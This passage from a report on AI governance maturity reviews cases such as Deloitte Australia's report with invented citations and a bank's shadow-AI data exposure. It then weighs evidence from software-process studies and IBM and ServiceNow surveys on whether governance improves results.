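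Mökander and his co-authors recommend adapting risk reviews to such differences, but their papers are less consistent about legal compliance. Mökander and Floridi want the same compliance checks across the company, while Mökander and colleagues point out that this is not always feasible because laws differ so much between countries and sectors.

AstraZeneca had about four full-time staff putting the principles into practice, roughly one for every 19,000 employees. Its staff also spent around 2,000 hours on the audit, about a year's work for one person, on top of the auditor's fee.

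Neither paper shows that AstraZeneca's AI became safer or fairer. The auditors examined people and processes but tested no AI systems. The researchers doubt that anyone can measure success in ethics well, and warn that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research. The study ended before ChatGPT appeared. Despite these limits, the study is the best of these sources on how long governance takes to reach the people it is meant to guide.

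### Community Bank and the unapproved application

CB Financial Services described an incident at its subsidiary Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Listed American companies use this type of filing to tell investors about important events. On 5 May 2026 the bank learned that somebody had handled customer information with an "unauthorized" AI application. The exposed data included names, dates of birth and social security numbers. The parent company judged the incident material on 7 May because of the amount and sensitivity of the data, and filed the report on 11 May.

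The bank's exact rule is unclear. The word "unauthorized" implies that software needed some form of approval, but CB Financial Services' filing mentions no AI policy. Manning's *The Six Level GenAI Governance Framework*, a chapter of a book on governing generative AI, states that the bank had a strict policy against unapproved software, but the filing does not confirm this. The rule matters because an employee who ignores a clear ban needs a different remedy from one who has never heard of it.

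Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, reports that an employee uploaded the data, and that the bank says it reached the application's supplier before a model could train on the data. The American law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) presumes that the employee wanted to work more efficiently.

The filing does not describe how the bank discovered the upload, so it is unclear whether any of the bank's safeguards worked. Its own monitoring may have caught the upload within hours, or a colleague may have happened to mention it months later.

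The filing also does not describe the bank's records. The bank had enough evidence to name the kinds of data involved, but on 11 May it was still investigating the incident's scope and cause and working out which customer data had been affected. The prompts may have been stored outside the bank's own systems, as with a handler's private chatbot at the insurer.

The chief executive, John Montgomery, signed the filing, and the bank notified customers and regulators. According to WSGR, several claimants' law firms had announced investigations by late May. Neither the filing nor WSGR's account identifies anyone at the bank who was in charge of AI.

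WSGR describes this as the first such filing triggered by unauthorised use of AI. It is very unlikely to be the first such incident, since almost half the employees surveyed by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy. The incident at Community Bank was disclosed because the bank's parent company is publicly traded and judged the incident material.

### Deloitte Australia and the books that did not exist

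The Australian case is much better documented because the government released the letters. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their benefit obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist.

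In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said it had proposed using generative AI to analyse the software's code, had set out the risks and had obtained the client's consent. Every team member had received training that covered confidentiality, the technology's limits and the need to check all outputs against their sources. Deloitte also had its own AI platform, MyAssist, in a private environment. An assessor using Kabir's model could have put much of this at stage 4, which includes mandatory training and platforms with built-in controls.

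The errors came from two other uses of AI at the end of the job. The team used MyAssist and ChatGPT to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. Formatting a citation is fairly safe, but a language model asked to complete one may well produce a plausible title or page number if the true one isn't in the material provided.

One invented book, on the rule of law in the welfare state, appeared on five pages of the report. Its supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, is a real scholar, and she confirmed that neither this book nor a second one existed. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and, according to the journalist's enquiry, cited it for a point about software design that had little to do with the article's argument. Fortune (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment.

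Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department caught these errors before the report appeared on the department's website. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed them and told journalists. The Australian Financial Review contacted Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report.

Within eleven days of the enquiry, Deloitte could reconstruct much of what had happened, including the tools, the two tasks and the material that staff had put in. Its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, knew much less. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the employment department had been informed of the cause of the errors, but letters in the employment department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) contradict this. On 8 September a deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote that Deloitte had at no point told the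 department that generative AI was the cause. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a review of the whole report. The corrected version records the AI use the department had agreed to. Deloitte's list of changes does not mention any note about the two uses that caused the errors.

The firm's explanation also changed. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with policy but had missed some errors. In a letter of apology on 14 October, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, took responsibility because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". If staff followed the procedure and still missed references to a non-existent book on five pages, Deloitte needs a better procedure, but if they skipped it, the firm needs a way to stop reports from leaving without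 the check. The apology (Deloitte, 2025) does not describe what went wrong in more detail.

Responsibility was clearer here than at Community Bank. The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. The department was a forum in Bovens's sense, because it could demand an explanation and withhold or reclaim money. Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations.

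### Counting the firms that did not fail

Nearly all large companies now say they have a policy, so cases that start from a failure, such as Deloitte's, can't show that policies and training do little.

Suppose that 980 of 1,000 large companies have a policy, in line with the 98% in EY's survey, and that a policy halves the yearly chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%. In a typical year, 49 companies with a policy would have a serious failure, along with 2 of the 20 without one. A journalist who wrote up all 51 failures would find that 96% of the companies had a policy, compared with 98% if policies had no effect. Two cases, or even fifty, are too few to show whether policies halve the risk or have no effect.

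The calculation leaves out the companies that avoided a failure. Other consulting teams probably also asked a chatbot to complete their citations, and some presumably checked each one, found the invented books and produced accurate reports that did not make the news.

Which failures become case reports also depends on how they are discovered. A Sydney academic could check Deloitte's references because the department had published the report, and Crawford could confirm that she had not written the books attributed to her. If Deloitte had delivered the report privately to a company, the references to invented books might still be in it.

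Deloitte could supply part of the missing comparison. For every report from the same year where staff had used AI on the citations, it could look up each reference and record whether anyone had checked the references before publication. If the checked reports contained far fewer invented works than the unchecked ones, that would be evidence that the rule helps when people follow it.

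## Evidence on whether higher maturity leads to better results

Deloitte's checked and unchecked reports would make a good comparison because the same firm wrote them in the same year. But a maturity level describes a whole organisation. To test whether a higher level brings better results, researchers have to compare many organisations or follow one until its level changes, and both kinds of study are easy to get wrong.

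### What a fair test needs

Someone outside the organisation has to rate its maturity. If a company's head of risk reports both its maturity level and its incidents, one who thinks well of the company will probably report a high level and few incidents. Across many companies, high maturity would then correlate with few reported incidents even if governance had no effect.

Researchers also have to measure the result separately from the maturity rating. In the hospital simulation by Prakash and colleagues, the two were not separate, because a hospital could reach level 2 only if it already had few incidents.

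To test whether higher maturity leads to better results, researchers have to rate organisations before those results occur. Many organisations write a policy and appoint an AI lead because something has gone wrong, so a survey the following year might find the most governance at the companies that had the worst problems.

A fair comparison also accounts for size, sector and amount of AI use. An insurer with 30 wrong letters out of 3 million has a lower error rate (10 per million) than one with 3 wrong letters out of 50,000 (60 per million). Larger companies tend to have more policies, so a researcher who compared only the totals could conclude that policies cause errors.

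Counting incidents is also misleading because organisations can report only the errors they detect. A better-governed firm may report more incidents than a less well-governed one because it detects more of its errors.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors in a year | 100 | 50 |
| Share that the firm detects | 20% | 80% |
| Errors it reports | 20 | 40 |
| Errors it misses | 80 | 10 |

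Firm B makes half as many errors as Firm A and misses only 10 of them, but it reports twice as many. It would report fewer than Firm A only if it detected less than 40% of its errors, so the easiest way for it to improve its apparent record is to check less. Similarly, if the insurer went from Firm A's position to Firm B's in a year, its board would see reported incidents double and might conclude that the new policy had failed.

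Researchers can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the outputs. They can also estimate the number of missed errors from two independent searches, as ecologists do when they count fish. Suppose the insurer's complaints team finds 30 wrong letters from March, an auditor working separately finds 20, and 12 letters are on both lists. The auditor found 12 of the team's 30, or 40%. If the auditor also found 40% of all the wrong letters, there were 50 in total (20 ÷ 0.4), and the team missed 20 of them. The true total is probably higher, because both searches are likely to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

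### Thirty software products from one firm

Studies of the Capability Maturity Model come closest to a fair test. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from a large IT firm. Products developed at higher maturity levels had better quality. Working at a higher level took extra time and effort, but the better quality saved more of both.

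*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, describes the work in more detail. One division of the firm wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a materials-planning system between 1984 and 1996. The researchers compared products, controlling for size, complexity and the ambiguity of the customer's requirements. A 1% rise in quality was associated with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort. On those figures, a product of twice the quality would take about 27% less time (2^−0.45 = 0.73) and 34% less effort (2^−0.61 = 0.66), before counting the extra effort of working at a higher maturity level.

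Higher quality was also associated with lower costs in seven of nine supporting activities, including management, quality assurance and computer operations. These savings were larger than the savings in development. At the insurer, a second person's check would take the claims department several minutes per letter, while much of the benefit would go to the complaints department. An evaluation that covered only the claims department could therefore make the check look like a waste of money.

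Agrawal and Chari report in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* that this group found a 1% improvement in process maturity went with a 1.589% increase in quality. If this relationship holds for whole levels, quality triples between level 1 and level 2 (2^1.589 = 3.0), then rises by factors of about 1.9, 1.6 and 1.4 at the later steps. These factors are only a rough guide, because the calculation treats level 4 as exactly twice as mature as level 2. But the 1998 paper also reports that quality improved less with each new initiative. If AI governance works similarly, an insurer would gain most by leaving level 1 and much less by moving from level 4 to level 5.

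### Fewer severe defects over twenty years

A count of defects gives a spelling mistake on a screen the same weight as a crash. Hewlett-Packard ran a programme to cut both its defects and its serious defects by a factor of ten. After nine years, defects per line of code had fallen by a factor of six, but critical and serious defects had fallen by a factor of only 2.5.

*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) therefore examined severity, using 7,545 defects from a 7.7-million-line inventory system that one firm developed for one customer over twenty years. In that time the firm rose from maturity level 1 to level 5, with a brief fall from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year.

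The study meets most conditions for a fair test. Appraisers from outside the site set the maturity levels, although some of them worked in other divisions of the same company. Each project got its level at the start of design, before anyone could find defects, and the researchers adjusted the level if the firm's processes improved during the project. The developer and the customer audited each other's defect reports and severity ratings. The researchers also allowed for size, complexity and ambiguous requirements.

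A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or stopped an important function from working. Among defects found before the customer accepted the software, the estimated chance that a defect was severe fell by about 2.7 percentage points with each extra maturity level. The association was much stronger among defects that users found afterwards. For an average project, the published coefficient implies that one extra level was associated with a fall of roughly 14 points, from about 61% to 47%.

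The share of severe defects could fall without their number falling, if better testing found more trivial ones. But Harter and colleagues point to earlier studies in which total defect rates also fell as maturity rose, and testing by the developer cannot explain the result for defects that users found.

A more serious difficulty is that the firm's maturity rose almost steadily over twenty years, while its engineers also learned the system and their tools improved. The one-year fall in maturity helps only a little to separate these effects. The number of defects also overstates the evidence, because defects from the same project share a maturity score. At an average of 175,000 lines per project, the 7.7 million lines of code come from about 44 projects. This firm may well be the same one as in the earlier papers, so the three papers shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

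Harter and colleagues found that higher maturity helped more with large or complex software, but less when the requirements were ambiguous. The effect of ambiguity matters for AI governance because some rules, such as "Do not intimidate customers", are less clear than others, such as "Cite only clauses that are in the contract". An insurer's staff could follow a mature process faithfully and still disagree about which letters intimidate customers.

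Balint (2010) found a related pattern in service work, which is closer to an insurer's business. When a large provider of outsourced services adopted a standard process framework, its performance on routine tasks improved at once and then kept improving faster than before, while its performance on variable tasks fell immediately. A month after introducing a standard checking routine, the insurer might therefore be writing better letters about ordinary burst pipes and worse ones about unusual claims.

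### Other firms, and what improvement cost them

Evidence from other companies mostly agrees, but the studies are weaker. Agrawal and Chari report that a Motorola unit had 890 defects per million lines of code (converted to a common measure) at level 2 and about 126 at level 5. That is a sevenfold improvement, while Harter's formula gives about fourfold. Herbsleb and colleagues (1997) surveyed people in software organisations, who, according to Harter and colleagues, reported that better processes had led to significantly fewer defects. But the respondents had often worked on the changes they were judging, so their answers are weaker evidence than audited defect records.

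Hughes Aircraft's 500-person software division spent $45,000 on an assessment and $400,000 on a two-year improvement programme, and estimated its savings at $2 million a year. Companies that spent money on such programmes and gained nothing had less reason to publish their figures.

Agrawal and Chari also cite a study that found no significant link between process improvement and development costs. It did find that software quality depended on how highly peers and supervisors rated the staff. Good engineers may both write better software and make it easier for a firm to reach a high maturity level, so some of the apparent benefit of maturity could come from the staff.

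Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four companies, all at CMM level 5. Of the factors they tested, only software size significantly predicted effort, development time and defects. They conclude that the main benefit of high maturity is consistency, since factors such as staff skill and deadline pressure no longer make much difference. The CMM's designers had predicted something similar. But the study included no projects at lower levels, so it cannot show that level 5 caused this consistency, and 37 projects are too few to rule out moderate effects from the other factors. Defects also remained hard to predict, with an average error of about 49%, compared with 12% for effort and time.

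### Why software defects are easier to count

Harter and colleagues could count defects because the developer and the customer had agreed in writing what the software should do. Users noticed when it failed because they needed it for their work, and they had a reason to report the failure because the contract obliged the developer to fix severe defects quickly. Automated tools counted the lines of code, so the researchers knew how much software the defects came from.

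The insurer has none of these advantages. Customers may never notice an invented exclusion. No contract between the insurer and its customers defines when a letter is unfairly intimidating. If some handlers use private chatbot accounts, the insurer does not know how many of its letters involve AI, so it cannot calculate an error rate.

Responsibility for an error is also less clear with generative AI than with conventional software. An engineer can usually reproduce a conventional program's failure, because the fault remains until somebody changes it. A chatbot that wrote a wrong letter may write a correct one the second time, and its supplier may have replaced the underlying model in the meantime. Without an audit trail, researchers could not tell whether poor governance or a change in the model caused the error.

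The insurer could copy the arrangement between the developer and the customer, who checked each other's counts. It might, for example, give a consumer organisation a random sample of letters and the related contracts. The two could agree beforehand on what counts as an error and how severe each type is.

### IBM's data on breaches

Some researchers have linked AI governance to measured losses. Each year, the research firm Ponemon Institute interviews breached organisations for the Cost of a Data Breach study, which IBM sponsors and analyses. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports the latest results, from 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million per breach.

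ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 32% of the organisations studied had an AI governance policy, 33% were developing one and 35% had none. These figures cannot show whether policies prevent breaches, because every organisation in the study had a breach. Testing that would also require the share with a policy among similar organisations that had no breach. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds confusion by applying the 68% without a policy only to organisations that had an AI-related incident.

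The study has more evidence on access controls, which determine who can log in to an AI system and what data they can reach. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the organisations that had suffered an attack on their AI models or applications lacked proper access controls. To interpret that figure, we need to know how common such controls were elsewhere. Only 40% of all 602 organisations used them on AI models and data, and ComplexDiscovery reports that 21% suffered an AI-related breach. These three percentages are enough to build a table comparing organisations with and without access controls.

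| | AI-related breach | Other breaches only | Total | Share with an AI-related breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 | 4% |
| No access controls | 116 | 245 | 361 | 32% |

The eightfold difference is large, but it holds only if both questions meant the same thing. The 92% lacked "proper" controls, and the interviewers asked about this after the breach, when someone whose AI system has just been attacked is likely to judge its controls improper. If about 40 of the 116 had told the interviewers elsewhere that they used access controls, the difference would disappear. The result is still plausible, because a stolen password does less harm if the system also requires a code from the owner's phone.

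### What each practice seemed to save

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the previous edition, covers 600 organisations and compares the cost of breaches at those with and without particular practices. The table shows the differences from the average cost that are most relevant to AI governance.

| Practice or condition | Difference in cost |
|---|---|
| Shadow AI | $200,321 higher |
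| Software that collects and analyses security logs | $212,061 lower |
| Quantum security tools | $196,951 lower |
| Employee training | $192,266 lower |
| AI governance technology | $191,893 lower |
| Identity and access management | $189,838 lower |
| AI governance policies | $147,097 lower |
| Board-level oversight | $110,772 lower |

Policies and board oversight were associated with smaller savings than training, logs and access management. This is only weak evidence that working safeguards matter more than documents, because the gap between training and policies is about $45,000, or 1% of the $4.44 million average cost. IBM also warns that it cannot calculate margins of error because it did not choose its sample scientifically. The chart gives the average cost as $4.88 million, apparently the previous year's figure.

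The row on quantum security tools is the best reason for caution. These tools mainly protect data against future quantum computers, and no quantum computer could break commercial encryption when these breaches happened. So the tools can hardly have saved much money, yet they seem to have saved more than training did. Organisations that buy them probably have larger security budgets and better security teams, which would reduce the cost of a breach anyway. The same could explain much of the apparent saving from AI policies. IBM examined each factor in isolation and acknowledges that factors it left out may explain some of its results.

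The figures on shadow AI are also hard to compare across years. In the 2025 edition, organisations with a lot of it had average breach costs of $4.74 million, compared with $4.07 million for those with little or none. In the 2026 edition, according to ComplexDiscovery, breaches involving shadow AI averaged $5.39 million, and the share of organisations reporting such incidents rose from 20% to 43%. More staff may well be using unapproved tools, but the share also depends on how hard organisations look, and only 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI. The study also recruits different organisations each year, so the rise does not show that any one of them got worse.

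Cost is an awkward measure of good governance because the total includes investigating the breach and notifying the people affected. An insurer that traces and writes to every customer whose medical notes leaked will spend more on both than one that never finds out who they were. The study also leaves out every harm that isn't a breach, so the letter about the burst pipe would not appear in it.

The study is a weak test of governance because people from the breached organisations described both their practices and their costs after the event, and IBM did not adjust the comparisons for size, sector or AI use. Its strength is its detailed cost estimates, which the researchers built up from separate activities in about six interviews per organisation. IBM, which sells security products that use AI and automation, announced that companies using these tools in security "cut breach costs" by almost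 $2 million, but the data show only that their costs were lower.

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, a later version of ComplexDiscovery's article, notes that IBM's 2026 report publishes only 20 of the 30 cost factors that IBM analysed. Readers can therefore check whether AI policies and training were again associated with similar savings only if those factors are among the 20.

### The returns of ServiceNow's leaders

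The software company ServiceNow links an overall maturity score to returns in its *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2026* (2026). Researchers surveyed 4,500 executives in 19 countries and scored their organisations out of 100, with an average of 51. ServiceNow reports that the top fifth, which it calls "Pacesetters", earned an average return of 160% on their AI investments.

ServiceNow's score partly measures results, because one of its seven "pillars" is "value creation". An organisation can therefore become a Pacesetter partly because its AI makes money.

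If the seven pillars counted equally and were independent of one another, each one, including value creation, would still have a correlation of 0.38 (1/√7) with the total score. Companies in the top fifth on the total would then average about half a standard deviation above the mean on value creation, which is better than roughly 70% of all companies. ServiceNow could report that leaders in AI maturity create more value even though governance had contributed nothing to that value.

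The same selection raises the leaders' governance scores. ServiceNow's *India’s enterprise AI investment surges 119%* (2026) reports that Pacesetters in Asia-Pacific scored 78 for AI governance and earned a return of 149%, while Indian organisations on average scored 55 for governance. ServiceNow advises Indian companies to close the gap by building governance, but it compares the best organisations in a region with all organisations in one country, and governance is one of the things it measures. The best fifth of Indian companies would presumably also score well above 55.

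Companies also cannot use the index to judge whether they are improving. The average score fell from 44 to 35 in ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2025* (2025), then rose to 51. The 2025 version used five pillars and a different research partner, so much of the 16-point rise may come from the new scale.

ServiceNow sells a platform for managing AI across a company and recommends that leaders unify their operations on a single platform. Like the MIT NANDA report, the index measures financial results, not trustworthy use.

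The table compares the three studies with the conditions for a fair test.

| | Outside rating | Separate result | Rating before result | Allowance for other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harter and colleagues on severe defects | Yes | Yes, with audits by both sides | Yes | Size, complexity and ambiguity, within one firm |
| IBM on breach costs | No | Partly, from the same organisations | No | No |
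| ServiceNow on returns | No | No, the score includes value creation | No | None reported |

### Where the research on AI governance stands

Most peer-reviewed work on AI governance has not tested whether higher maturity leads to better results. Reuel and colleagues used risk exposure to explain companies' maturity scores, but did not test whether companies with higher scores made fewer errors. Frimpong and Botchey grouped organisations by their self-rated maturity. Acharya did relate maturity to incidents, but only in a simulation.

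Neither these researchers nor IBM or ServiceNow followed the same organisations over several years with ratings from outside assessors. Harter and colleagues had twelve years of records for their first papers and twenty for the later one. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so no study of generative AI could yet cover six years.

Researchers don't need to wait that long, however. They could rate the governance maturity of forty insurers this year, then next year count the wrong clauses in 500 letters from each. Insurers sell similar products and write similar letters, so this would avoid many of the differences that make a survey of all industries hard to interpret. A study of only forty insurers could miss a modest effect, but it would be a much fairer test than a survey of 4,500 executives.

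### Testing one practice at a time

The evidence is somewhat better on single practices than on overall maturity levels, mainly because each practice has a specific result to look for. If access controls work, fewer outsiders should get into AI systems, and IBM's figures fit that expectation. Assurance reviews can be judged by whether they find faults, and most companies in EY's survey that ran them found problems. Policies and board oversight affect the final work, such as a letter, through more steps, and researchers have measured fewer of those steps.

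Researchers studying logging should measure how often a company can explain why a letter was wrong and how quickly it finds other customers with the same problem. A log does not make a chatbot more accurate, so a study that looked for fewer errors at companies with logs might find no benefit.

An organisation can also test a single practice by experiment, which it cannot do with its maturity level. Suppose 3% of the insurer's letters contain a wrong clause, and it wants to know whether a second person's check would halve that. For a few weeks, software randomly assigns each AI-drafted letter to the usual process or the extra check. Before the letters go out, an auditor who doesn't know each letter's group compares it with the contract and corrects any errors, so that the experiment doesn't harm customers.

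The insurer would need about 1,500 letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 1.5%. At five minutes a letter, the extra checks would take 125 hours and the audit another 250. Random assignment spreads simple and difficult claims evenly between the groups, so the insurer doesn't have to adjust for difficulty. The audit also finds about the same share of the errors in each group, which avoids the problem that made Firm B look worse than Firm A.

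The experiment should cover both a quiet period and a busy one, because a check that halves errors in a quiet month might not reduce them in the week after a storm.
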